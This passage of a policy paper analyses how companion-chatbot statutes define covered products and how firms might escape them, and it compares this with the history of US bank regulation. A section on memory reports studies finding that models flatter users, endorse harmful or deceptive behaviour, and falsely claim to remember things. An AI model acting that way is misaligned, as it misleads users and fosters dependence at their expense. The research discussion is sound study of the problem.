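
The firm has a better case if users store the information themselves. The chatbot could end each conversation with a summary and invite the user to paste it into the next one. The system would then retain nothing between sessions, and the firm would argue that, under the 2026 clause, it acquired the information only when the user pasted it in. A court could hardly reject that argument in every case, because a child who mentioned her parents' divorce on Monday and again on Tuesday could then get no useful answer on Tuesday.

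But once retelling counts as a fresh disclosure, the firm can make retelling easier. It could offer a button that pastes the summary, and then a setting that pastes it automatically, which works the same way as ordinary memory. The clause sets no point at which the exemption ends. Many users wouldn't bother to copy notes by hand, so that version does reduce how much the chatbot recalls, but the button hardly reduces it.

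Another company could also supply the memory. A phone's operating system might keep a profile of the phone's owner and pass it to any chatbot the owner opens. The chatbot's operator would say that somebody else retains the information. But California's wording concerns whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship across interactions, and a chatbot built to draw on such a profile can do that no matter who stores the profile.

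The 2026 clause is weakest here, because it covers only information acquired from the user. Read literally, it allows a chatbot to use a data broker's profile of a child, however old the profile is. It is also unclear whether the clause covers inferences. Suppose a boy describes his panic attacks and the application saves only "prefers a calm tone and short answers". The firm could argue that this note is its own conclusion and contains nothing about his health. Loomba and Leong point out that California's privacy act expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. New York's clause has no such language.

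The purposes in article 47 allow an even easier change. A firm could keep the same notes and record in its design documents that they are there for accuracy or safety. Users would notice nothing, so L, the value lost by the redesign, would be close to zero. The decision about Ford's vans suggests that a court might consider what the notes do, whatever the documents say, and notes that shape every conversation do personalise it. The firm could more easily deny that it intended to encourage engagement. The documents would not help the firm under the other two wordings, which contain no test of purpose.

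Finally, a firm could delete the memory but keep the character. The companion would have the same name, voice and life story in every session, and the user would remember earlier conversations even though the system stored none. This product is clearly outside article 47, which covers only systems that retain memory between sessions. Under California's wording, a plaintiff could argue that a relationship continues even if only the user remembers it.

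The user might not notice the loss, because a model could agree that it remembers their holiday when it has no record of one. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for excessive personalisation, checks whether models agree that they remember things that are not in their memory store.

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State opposed an early version of article 48 and urged legislators to let the existing companion law work first. That advice is limited because the existing law would not apply to a companion that cannot recall earlier sessions.

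### Working through the twelve-hour clause

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at 20:00 that her team has dropped her and that she feels worthless. Whether the chatbot may use this in a later reply depends on when it replies and whether she is still in the same session.

| | Reply at 07:00, after 11 hours | Reply at 09:00, after 13 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Same session** | May use it | May not: over twelve hours old |
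| **New session** | May not: from a previous session | May not, on both grounds |

Whether the session has ended matters at 07:00 but not at 09:00. Article 48 does not define "session", as Brinsa also notes. A firm could end one when the user closes the app, after half an hour without a message, or only when the user logs out. Firms that value memory will wait for the user to log out, but that gains them at most twelve hours. If the clause had mentioned only previous sessions, a firm could have avoided it by never ending a session.

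The period can restart when the girl repeats what she said earlier. If the chatbot asks at 07:00 how practice is going and she talks about the team again, the operator can argue that it may use what she says until 19:00. Article 48 separately restricts unprompted questions about emotions, but a neutral question can lead to the same subject.

The clause's final wording restricts use but not storage. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, described it on the New York State Senate website as covering "storing and use" of such data, but that was when the bill was introduced, before two rounds of amendments. An operator may therefore keep a transcript, provided that replies do not draw on the restricted parts. In a long session, this could mean removing messages from the model's input while they are still on the user's screen. Separating personal matters from everything else would need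 another classifier, which would make errors of its own, so many operators may instead remove everything older than twelve hours.

That would sacrifice some helpful uses. Brinsa recounts an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The clause may bar the chatbot from using the earlier disclosure to warn the child. The operator could handle this case by telling every child that the bar contains peanuts.

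General warnings work less well when the danger is apparent only from what the user said before. Suppose a boy says on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks for help with a goodbye letter. Read literally, the clause prevents the chatbot from connecting the two, because Monday's statement concerns his mental health and came from a previous session. Article 48 leaves in force the duty in article 47 to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, so a court might allow the chatbot to use Monday's statement, but operators can't be sure of that until a court does.

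### California's memory setting for children

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, handles these cases better. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must disable "persistent conversational memory" by default, and only a parent may change the setting. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, defines this memory as the chatbot's "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations". The definition excludes the use of information necessary to ensure the child's safety, so the chatbot could still warn about the peanuts and connect the goodbye letter with the previous day's conversation.

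An earlier, stricter version of the bill, which the Assembly's privacy committee analysed on 1 July 2026, required chatbots to run in "ephemeral mode" for children unless a parent consented to memory. In that mode the operator had to delete conversation histories, logs and personal input from its systems within 48 hours. The enacted law has no ephemeral mode, and it governs what the chatbot uses rather than what the operator stores. After certain incidents, it also requires operators to keep records of conversations that indicate self-harm, and to do so for at least three years, which deletion within 48 hours would have made hard.

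The legislature also narrowed the definition of memory. The July version covered the use of "information or analysis from prior conversations or interactions", which would have included the note about a calm tone. The enacted wording drops "analysis", so a firm can more easily argue that it may keep its conclusions if it sets aside the conversations they came from.

The enacted law also excludes information necessary to "enable user preferences". That makes sense for text size or reading level, but a companion firm might also invite children to fill in a form about how they like to be treated and what they want to be asked about. The word "necessary" limits the exclusion, though it is unclear how far, because almost any fact about a person can be stated as a preference.

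For users aged 16 and 17, the law permits a version of the endless conversation. Stored chats that the teenager can choose to continue do not count as persistent memory if the operator does not use them to build durable profiles. Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day restrict this. It appears that the operator may also provide full memory by default at these ages if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier talk on high-risk topics.

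The law's scope has a weakness because it borrows SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. An operator could obey the law by disabling memory for children, then argue that the children's version cannot sustain a relationship across interactions and so is not a companion chatbot. If that argument succeeded, the operator would also escape the other duties, including the children's crisis protocol. It would probably fail, because a court would have to treat the relationship trait as a requirement and overlook that a parent can turn memory back on, even though the definition depends on what the system is able to do. Still, a law's coverage should not depend on a feature that the same law orders firms to switch off. New York avoided the problem in article 48 by leaving memory out of the definition of a covered system.

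### Whether removing memory reduces the harm

Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Memory could make this worse by giving the model more of the user's beliefs to agree with.

In the most direct test, *PersistBench* (2026) gave five models the same 200 queries with and without stored memories about the user. Removing the memories reduced sycophancy substantially in every model, but the models still failed about 30% of the time on average. That figure may be too high, because the AI judge had the memories in both conditions and could have marked an answer as sycophantic for matching a belief the model had never been shown. It also isn't a rate for ordinary conversation, since the queries came from a test of sycophancy.

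The form of the memory also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models with memory systems to models that received the earlier chat history. Across three memory systems, five chat regimes and five models, the memory systems produced more sycophancy. The extraction step, in which software turns conversations into notes, increased sycophancy substantially. One plausible reason is that a short note keeps the user's opinion but loses the discussion around it.

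This result suggests that an endless conversation may reduce sycophancy by accident, because the firm supplies the transcript itself instead of notes, at least until the thread becomes so long that the firm starts to summarise it. The result also gives some support to California's rule for older teenagers, which permits stored chats but not durable profiles.

The effect of memory on sycophancy also varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to further increases in agreement with the user, but found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building profiles. Context about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic either. A firm may therefore be able to keep memory and reduce some of the harm through training. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system ignores, limits, updates or uses a stored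 memory as the situation requires.

Sycophancy can also harm users when the system uses no memory. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in March 2026, found that a single interaction with a sycophantic system made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. Users also came to trust such systems more and to want to use them again. AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. California's Senate Judiciary Committee cited the paper in its analysis of SB 1119.

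The evidence that memory causes attachment or dependence is weaker. The benchmarks score only a model's answers, and the studies of people tested the effects of exposure to sycophancy rather than memory. Together they suggest it is plausible that memory increases sycophancy, which then increases reliance, but neither kind of study tested both steps.

On this evidence, removing memory probably removes some of the harm from sycophancy but leaves much of it. That is a reasonable argument for restricting memory directly, as New York and California now do for children, but a weak one for making memory a condition of article 47. A companion without memory would then escape the crisis protocol, and it would also be worse at recognising a user whose warning signs are spread over several days.

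## Testing a criterion based on simulating a relationship

A definition that leaves out memory has to describe the relationship more directly, and a relationship is harder to observe than a stored note. Legislatures have tried wording based on what the firm designed the product to do, what the product can do, what the firm markets it as, and what it outputs. Each approach needs different evidence, and a firm can change some of these things much more easily than others.

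### The evidence for each wording

New York's article 47 uses a design test. To prove that a firm designed its chatbot to simulate a relationship, the attorney general needs evidence such as planning documents, the firm's standing instructions to the model, and the results of experiments on how long users stay. The firm holds nearly all of this evidence, and its lawyers can influence what employees write down.

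A product's design can also reveal its purpose, as the missing headrests did in Ford's vans. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes court documents from December 2024 that listed the human-like cues at Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The cues included typing indicators, programmed pauses, and fillers such as "um". None of these improves an answer, so the most likely reason to add them is to make the character seem human.

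A regulator can gather evidence for California's capability test by using the product. Testers could talk to the chatbot for a few weeks and record whether it behaves like a friend. But whether a chatbot meets someone's social needs depends partly on the person. People confided in ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, even though it reflected their sentences back as questions. If users confiding in a chatbot is enough to show that it meets their social needs, almost any fluent chatbot could qualify.

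Washington's law may reach nearly as far. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company using a chatbot in the state to build brand loyalty "may easily stray" into the companion chatbot category. Lawyers do not always distinguish what a chatbot can do from what it is designed to do. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026) describes the products that California covers as "designed to engage users" in ways that can meet social needs.

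Marketing is the easiest evidence to collect, because anyone can save an advertisement or an app-store listing, but it is also the easiest for a firm to change. Developers supply their apps' internal identifiers and age ratings themselves. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io, an ad quality firm, found one "girlfriend" app with the internal identifier of a QR scanner and another with that of a video editor. Of 306 companion apps available in both major app stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on Apple's App Store.

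A law that covered only products marketed as companions would therefore be very easy to escape. Connecticut uses marketing more sensibly, to limit an exemption. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a chatbot used only for purposes such as customer service or education is exempt, as long as nobody markets it to consumers as a companion. A firm cannot gain the exemption through advertising alone.

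An output test depends on what the chatbot says in conversation. New York's article 48 uses one for children and for users whose age the operator has not checked, restricting outputs that state or imply a personal relationship with the user. The evidence is in transcripts, which can come from test accounts, complaints or the operator's logs. Because a model's replies vary, the regulator must also decide how many restricted replies are enough to matter. If "I missed you" appears once in 10,000 conversations, a filter has probably failed, but if it appears in every greeting, the firm probably intended it.

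Outputs therefore work better as the subject of a duty than as the basis for a law's scope, because a firm needs to know before launch whether the law applies.

### How a firm could keep the relationship

A companion chatbot can invite users to confide in it without asking a question, which article 47 requires. "I've been worried about you all day" draws much the same reply as "How are you feeling?" Article 48 restricts unprompted "questions or content" about the user's emotions. It also restricts outputs suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, so an operator could not avoid it by using "I felt lonely without you" instead. California's capability test does not depend on how the sentence is phrased.

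A firm that wants to keep the questions could get the user to request them. During set-up, the app offers a check-in every night at nine, and the user accepts. The firm then argues that the nightly question is neither unprompted nor unsolicited. But article 47 covers questions that are "unprompted or unsolicited", so the state can reply that a question the user solicited during set-up is still covered if nothing she wrote that night prompted it. The firm's case would be even weaker if the check-ins were on by default. Under a capability test, it doesn't matter who starts the conversation.

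The firm could also let users create the characters. Character.AI had more than 18 million user-created characters by May 2026, according to Rijo. A firm that supplies a blank form for inventing a character can argue that it designed a writing tool and that its users designed the relationships. The state would answer that the firm built the memory, the voice and the pauses. California's law avoids this argument because it defines the operator as whoever makes available a platform that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", regardless of who wrote the characters. A test based on marketing would work poorly here, since users write the characters' descriptions and the firm's own advertisements need never mention friendship.

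Relabelling the product works best against marketing tests and loosely worded exemptions. An early draft of article 48, on the New York State Senate website, listed romantic partner, friend, family member, coach and counselor among the roles that a chatbot could not claim. The enacted wording covers any personal or professional relationship and any "authority figure role", so calling the companion a coach does not take it outside the rule. The drawback is that a genuine tutoring bot for children must also avoid implying that it is the child's tutor.

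Connecticut's law stops some relabelling. It exempts a "narrow, task-specific tool" that deals with a discrete topic or function, but only if the tool's primary function is not to discuss mental health. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes this exemption as narrower than similar ones in other states. A companion relabelled as a wellness app would gain little from it. Connecticut's separate exemption for health support tools would not help either, because that exemption does not cover anything with human-like features. Neither condition prevents a firm from calling its companion a tutor. A firm that called it a game would face the same strict limits on conversation as in California.

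Finally, a design test is hard to apply when several firms share the work. If one supplies the model, another writes the character and a third runs the app, no single firm designed the whole relationship. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) observes that companies that license a chatbot may have limited visibility into its capabilities and design. The best evidence of purpose may then belong to a supplier rather than the operator. Capability and output tests avoid this problem because a regulator can apply them to the finished product, but the law must still assign the duty to someone.

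Connecticut's law exempts a supplier that does not "solely determine" the specific use case, user interface or deployment context. Protecting some suppliers is reasonable because, as Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* points out in discussing a federal bill, open-source developers have little control over what others build with their models.

However, because of the word "solely", a supplier may keep the exemption even if it helps plan a companion, as long as it shares the decisions. The clause also applies to anyone who provides a system "to another individual or entity", and a user is an individual, so an app firm whose users write their own characters could argue that it does not solely determine the use case. It would probably lose, because it alone determines the interface, but the drafter could have prevented the argument by limiting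 the clause to firms that supply operators.

Under New York's article 48, a court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. This discourages an operator from putting its chatbot in a subsidiary with no assets, but it does not cover three independent firms that each supply part of the chatbot.

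### One companion app under four tests

Consider an invented app called Pia. Its character remembers what users say, talks with them about their lives and asks every evening how they are feeling. The store listing calls Pia "the friend who always listens". Its maker considers two changes, each applied separately to the original:

1. **New openings.** Pia no longer asks about feelings unprompted. She says "I missed you today, and I've been a bit low", and users can switch on a nightly check-in.
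2. **A new label.** The listing now describes Pia as a Spanish tutor, and each conversation begins with five words of vocabulary. Everything else stays the same, including the evening question.

The tests include Connecticut's definition because, as enacted, it differs from Colorado's, although Tobey and colleagues group the two together. Connecticut requires a system to give adaptive, human-like responses and to be "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Unlike California, it does not require the system to meet social needs. Its definition includes human-like features only as an example of how a system might qualify, and makes the ability to sustain a relationship a separate requirement.

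| | Original Pia | New openings | Spanish tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York 2025** | Covered | Probably escapes: no unprompted emotional questions | Arguable: all three traits remain, but the stated purpose is teaching |
| **California** | Covered | Covered | Covered: no exemption for consumer tutoring |
| **Colorado type** | Covered | Covered | Probably covered: the exemptions do not fit |
| **Connecticut** | Covered | Covered | Arguable: the firm could claim an exemption for education or for task-specific tools |

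In New York, the new openings would end the operator's duty under article 47 to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, even though Pia's talk of feeling low may encourage users to disclose suicidal thoughts. Article 48 would still apply if the user was a child or the maker had not checked the user's age.

The uncertainty over whether California's two listed traits are requirements does not affect Pia, who has both in every version.

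Calling Pia a tutor could bring it under an exemption, depending on how the exemption is drafted. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), as amended by the House, exempted educational tools only in a school setting, and only if their makers had not designed them to simulate emotional companionship. A Senate committee removed the words "narrowly tailored" from this exemption but kept both conditions. The bill's exemption for narrow topics applied only to programs that could not maintain dialogue about suicide, so it would not cover Pia, which can.

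The result under Connecticut's law is less certain. Pia's maker could argue that every conversation is Spanish practice, whatever its subject, and that teaching Spanish is a "discrete function". The best reply is that Connecticut has a separate exemption for classroom tools, which excludes any that offer "open-ended conversational companionship". That condition would have little effect if a companion could qualify as a tutor under a looser exemption. Relabelling Pia as a tutor would also lose the maker customers who were searching for a friend.

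### China's test of continuing emotional interaction

China's national rules define the product by its emotional interaction with users. Singer and Sheehan (2026) say the draft rules, released in the last days of 2025, targeted addiction and other psychological harms. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) explain in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft covered services that both simulate human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles and interact emotionally with people.

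Five government agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The final definition requires continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). This added requirement makes it easier to exclude a helpline bot that consoles a caller once. It also gives firms something new to dispute, particularly if their companion bot keeps no record of earlier conversations.

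The Chinese exclusions are harder to misuse than Connecticut's. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research as examples of excluded services, because they do not involve ongoing emotional interaction. A tutor that does provide such interaction would therefore not be excluded just because it is labelled a tutor. All three versions of Pia would probably fall within the Chinese definition.

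The measures also contain user thresholds, but these do not determine whether a service is covered. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial regulator before it launches a covered service or adds such a feature to an existing product, and also when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a firm divides 240,000 monthly users equally among three apps, and the regulator counts each app separately, the firm avoids the assessment triggered by growth but has to do three assessments at launch instead of one.

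App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before listing it. This gives someone other than the provider a reason to examine the product, although a store could still miss a companion app that presents itself as a QR scanner.

The fines are small. A provider faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if it endangers life or health and causes harm. New York could seek that much for two days of violations. An order to stop providing the service is a greater threat, because a successful firm could lose its whole Chinese business.

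It is unclear how far the measures apply outside China. 贾 and 龙 thought the draft's wording could include services supplied from abroad to the public in China. Latham & Watkins thinks the final measures are unlikely to cover offshore providers, because China's earlier rules on generative AI expressly mention such providers and the measures do not.

The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the definition's central concept needs refinement and that the position of regulated firms is unclear. They propose a general definition followed by a list of examples. They also propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would address cases where one firm supplies the model and another runs the app.

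China's duties also fit its definition more closely than the American crisis protocols fit theirs. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that providers must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or damage their real relationships. A service without continuing emotional interaction is less likely to do those things. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts this approach with American law, which leaves users to choose their artificial relationships and intervenes mainly to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide.

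### Whether the criterion tracks the harm

Much companionship takes place on products that nobody sells as companions. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.9% of messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% as games and role-play. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% is roughly 340 million a week. Not all of those messages involved companionship, since the category would also include asking how to word an apology to a sister.

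Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant were emotional, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Rijo puts Character.AI's audience at more than 20 million people a month. A law confined to dedicated companion apps would cover the products where companionship is most concentrated, but it would miss many conversations with general-purpose assistants.

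Some of the missed conversations may be dangerous. Healthier Colorado (2026), a campaign group, says a study in *JAMA Network Open* found that millions of young Americans had asked generative AI for mental health advice. According to the group, more than 40% were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. People can ask for advice without having a relationship with the system, so a definition based on a relationship could exclude products that need a crisis protocol.

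The lawsuits involve both kinds of product. The parents of 14-year-old Sewell Seltzer III sued over his use of Character.AI, and Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over ChatGPT. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* describes another suit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions that led to a murder-suicide. A father has sued Google, alleging that Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life.

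These are allegations, and lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is or which kind of product causes more of it. Google responded that Gemini had referred the user to a crisis hotline several times. If so, the main duty in the state laws would not have been enough in that case.

According to Public Knowledge, the Setzer and Raine families relied on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law. Those claims don't depend on whether the product is a companion chatbot under a state statute. A firm that redesigns its chatbot to escape the statute can therefore still be sued this way, and also dropping the crisis protocol may worsen its legal position.

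Controlled evidence only weakly supports distinguishing personal from impersonal use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment with 981 people using ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

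That last result is a correlation, and may arise because lonely people use chatbots more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment could not compare using one with not using one. An assigned topic is also a weaker treatment than a companion that has been given a name, a life story and a reason to miss the user. Still, the experiment varied something close to what article 47 calls a dialogue about personal matters, and found no clear harm from it.

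Companions can also help, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. A further study found reductions over a week. The evidence suggests that feeling heard explained much of the benefit. A firm that made its companion less attentive to fall outside the definition might therefore take away some of that comfort, while people who used it for hours a day kept doing so.

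## What happened when financial firms were defined by function

The state laws on companion chatbots are too new to show how firms respond over decades. American financial law has often defined firms by what they do since the 1960s, so it provides a longer record. The closest match to a conjunctive test like New York's is the definition of a bank, which Congress narrowed twice and then spent years trying to fix.

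### Nonbank banks

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 placed companies that controlled banks under the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It restricted their purchases of banks in other states and barred them from owning most other kinds of business, so a retailer covered by the act could not keep both its shops and its bank.

Congress first defined a bank by its charter and later by its functions, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986). The original definition covered any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company. That included industrial banks, which were small lenders to wage earners, and the Federal Reserve saw no policy reason to cover them. In 1966 Congress therefore limited the definition to institutions whose depositors have "a legal right to withdraw on demand". In 1970 it also required that the institution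 "engages in the business of making commercial loans", meaning loans to businesses.

Congress made the 1970 change largely to benefit one company, Boston Safe Deposit and Trust, which managed other people's property and made no commercial loans. The Federal Reserve told senators that the new wording would probably affect nobody else. But Congress used general words instead of naming the company, so any institution could fall outside the definition by giving up commercial lending.

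The same 1970 law that opened this loophole also closed an older one. The 1956 act had applied only to companies with two or more banks, and large banks had avoided it by organising under a parent that owned just one. In 1965 there were 550 such parents, whose banks held $15.1 billion of deposits. By the end of 1969 there were more than 890, and their banks held about $181 billion, or 43% of all deposits in insured commercial banks. The 1970 law brought these parents under the act.

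Few firms used this loophole in its first ten years. In August 1980, the conglomerate Gulf and Western won permission to buy Fidelity National Bank, which had sold its commercial loans and promised to make no more. The Federal Reserve agreed in March 1981 that Fidelity was not a bank under the act. A furniture company and a securities firm soon obtained similar institutions, which became known as nonbank banks. They had bank charters and federal deposit insurance, and an ordinary customer would have struggled to tell them from other banks.

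*Information on Nonbank Banks* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, measured the rush that followed. Firms had filed 53 applications for national charters before April 1984. In March of that year, the Federal Reserve let U.S. Trust, a New York banking company, expand its Florida subsidiary on condition that it did not combine demand deposits with commercial loans. Firms filed another 388 applications over the next fourteen months. Most came from companies that already owned ordinary banks and wanted to cross state lines. Applications show only what firms planned, and a Florida court blocked new national charters from February 1985, so the figures don't measure how many firms actually left.

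The proposed institutions gave up very little. One applicant that planned not to make commercial loans listed more than 30 other services, including mortgages, credit cards, checking accounts, safe deposit boxes and Christmas savings clubs.

Of the 388 applications, 42% proposed to drop demand deposits. GAO had expected proposals to drop commercial loans to be far more common, since deposits were valuable and a sister company could lend to businesses instead. One reason for the difference may have been the NOW (negotiable order of withdrawal) account. Its holder can write what looks and works like a check, but the bank keeps a right, almost never used, to require advance notice of a withdrawal. A federal appeals court held in 1984 that, because of this right, NOW accounts were not demand deposits. One large banking company told GAO that it had added NOW accounts to its plans after the ruling.

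When Congress chose the deposit element in 1966, a bank could avoid it only by not offering checking accounts. NOW accounts first appeared in Massachusetts in 1972. By January 1985, they and a higher-yielding version made up 26% of the combined total of NOW and demand deposits, up from 10% four years earlier. L, the value a firm loses by dropping an element, had fallen sharply even though the element's wording had not changed.

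A second reason was that the Federal Reserve had broadened its reading of "commercial loan" to include purchases of commercial paper (short-term corporate debt) and of other banks' certificates of deposit. Two large banking companies told the auditors that this was a major factor in their decision to drop demand deposits and keep commercial loans. When a definition covers only firms that meet every element, making one element harder to avoid gives firms more reason to drop another.

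#### The Federal Reserve's attempt to widen the terms

In 1984 the Federal Reserve broadened both elements of the definition by regulation. Demand deposits now included any deposit payable on demand "as a matter of practice", which covered NOW accounts. Commercial loans now included all loans except those to individuals for personal, family, household or charitable purposes, as well as purchases of commercial paper and similar instruments. A firm could no longer avoid the definition by using a close substitute for either element.

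All eight justices who took part in *Dimension* rejected the regulation. The Court held that a legal right to withdraw a deposit cannot mean the same as being able to withdraw it in practice. It also found that bankers used "commercial loan" for credit that a lender negotiates directly with a business, and that the Federal Reserve itself had used that narrower meaning throughout the 1970s.

The Federal Reserve also argued that the act's plain purpose was to regulate firms "functionally equivalent" to banks. The Court saw much merit in such a rule and agreed that NOW accounts generally served the same purpose as checking accounts. But it said that Congress had listed specific transactions rather than functional equivalents, and that only Congress could fix the list.

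The act let the Federal Reserve issue regulations to "prevent evasions" (quoted in *Wilshire Oil*, 1981, on Justia). In *Wilshire Oil*, an appeals court sided with the regulator against a company whose bank kept its checking accounts and merely reserved a right to demand notice before withdrawals. But in *Dimension* the Supreme Court later held that the power allowed the Federal Reserve to police within the act's boundaries, not to move them. A court could rule the same way against a state attorney general who relied on an anti-evasion clause to widen a chatbot definition.

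Some lawyers think courts and supervisors should read such rules less literally. Tröger (2014), in *How Special Are They?*, argues that narrow readings create much of the room for arbitrage in finance, and that supervisors could close some of it by interpreting existing rules by their purpose. This approach is more promising where a statute uses a loose term. The words "legal right" left little to interpret, so a firm that offered NOW accounts had a very low chance of losing in court (q).

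The regulator had more success with conditions on individual approvals. It barred some parents from providing administrative support to their nonbank banks, and several companies said this could make the institutions too expensive to run. The Federal Reserve's own staff soon suggested that such an absolute ban was unnecessary.

#### The 1987 statute and the firms still outside

The U.S. Congress's *Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987* opens with the words "To regulate nonbank banks". Under its definition, an institution is a bank if it has federal deposit insurance, or if it meets the old test of both accepting demand deposits and making commercial loans.

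Judged by the two questions for any criterion, deposit insurance is a far better element than the ones it supplemented. It was expensive to drop, because insured deposits were a cheap source of money and a main attraction of owning a nonbank bank, so few firms would give them up to avoid the act. Dropping it would also reduce at least part of the harm, because the firm would no longer expose the public insurance fund to its losses.

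Congress did not fix the definition until more than six years after the Gulf and Western decision. By then Sears had a nonbank bank whose deposits had grown from $27 million to $1.05 billion in a single year. Owners of nonbank banks fought the change in what a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (1988) called "a long and bitter struggle", and Congress let existing nonbank banks continue, subject to limits on their growth and activities.

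Congress also exempted several kinds of institution by name, including industrial loan companies, the successors of the small lenders that had prompted the 1966 amendment. Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026) sets out the terms. The institution must come from a state that, on 5 March 1987, required such lenders to have federal deposit insurance or was considering a law to that effect. It must also either hold no more than $100 million in assets or not accept demand deposits. Because NOW accounts are still allowed, the demand-deposit test has the same weakness as a condition of the exemption that it had when it failed as part of the definition.

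In 1987 industrial loan companies had combined assets of $4.2 billion. By 2007 they had $270 billion, much of it in a few institutions that were owned by securities firms and took in cash from the firms' brokerage clients. Merrill Lynch's alone had $78 billion. Several of the largest closed or became ordinary banks during the financial crisis.

Walmart's 2005 application to open an industrial bank drew so much opposition that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures these banks' deposits, stopped approving new ones for commercial owners. Approvals remained rare until 2026, when the agency conditionally approved banks for Ford, General Motors, Stellantis and the brokerage Edward Jones. Lawson and Mangulabnan (2026) counted seven applications between the start of 2025 and early March 2026, the most since the financial crisis, though advisers they interviewed expected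 no surge. *FDIC clears way for Ford, General Motors to set up industrial banks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ordinary banks still object to the charter, saying it lets commercial firms engage improperly in banking.

These owners still face some regulation. According to Goodwin, the FDIC now requires a parent outside the Federal Reserve's supervision to consent to examination, report every year, support the institution's capital and hold fewer than half the seats on its board. The three carmakers' institutions must also keep capital equal to 15% of assets. But the parents avoid the limit on their other businesses, and a carmaker could hardly own an insured bank without the exemption.

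The conditions may deter some applicants. Nissan withdrew its application in August 2026 after a difficult financial year and a review of the project's "scope, timing and requirements" (Sanneh 2026, *Nissan pulls ILC application*). A month later, another exemption from 1987, for credit card banks, came back into use when the OCC conditionally approved a charter for the card issuer Mission Lane (Lucy 2026, *OCC approves first CEBA credit card bank in 20 years*). An exemption can go almost unused for decades and become valuable when regulators or markets change, so a drafter can't judge it only by who would use it now.

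### Money market funds and the ceiling on deposit interest

From the 1930s, federal law barred banks from paying interest on demand deposits and let regulators cap the rate on savings deposits. The rules, known as Regulation Q, were meant to stop banks from competing for deposits with high interest rates and then making risky loans to pay the interest. They applied only to deposits at banks.

A money market fund, first offered to the American public in the early 1970s, pools savers' money and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and large companies. Savers legally owned shares in the fund rather than deposits, so the caps on deposit interest did not apply. Fund managers kept the share price at one dollar and let shareholders write checks, which made the shares much like a bank account without deposit insurance.

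The definition had the same gap throughout the decade, but savers had little reason to move their money into the funds while market interest rates were near the cap. The funds held about $4 billion at the end of 1977. Market rates then rose above 15%, while banks could pay only 5.25% on an ordinary savings account, and by the end of 1981 the funds held more than $180 billion.

In March 1980, as part of a wider programme of credit controls, the Federal Reserve required money market funds to set aside 15% of any growth in their assets, but it dropped the requirement within months. Congress mainly responded by removing the caps on savings rates that savers were avoiding. In 1980 it ordered the caps phased out over six years, and in 1982 it told regulators to let banks offer an insured account that could compete with the funds. Banks drew hundreds of billions of dollars into these accounts within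 months, and money market funds shrank during 1983.

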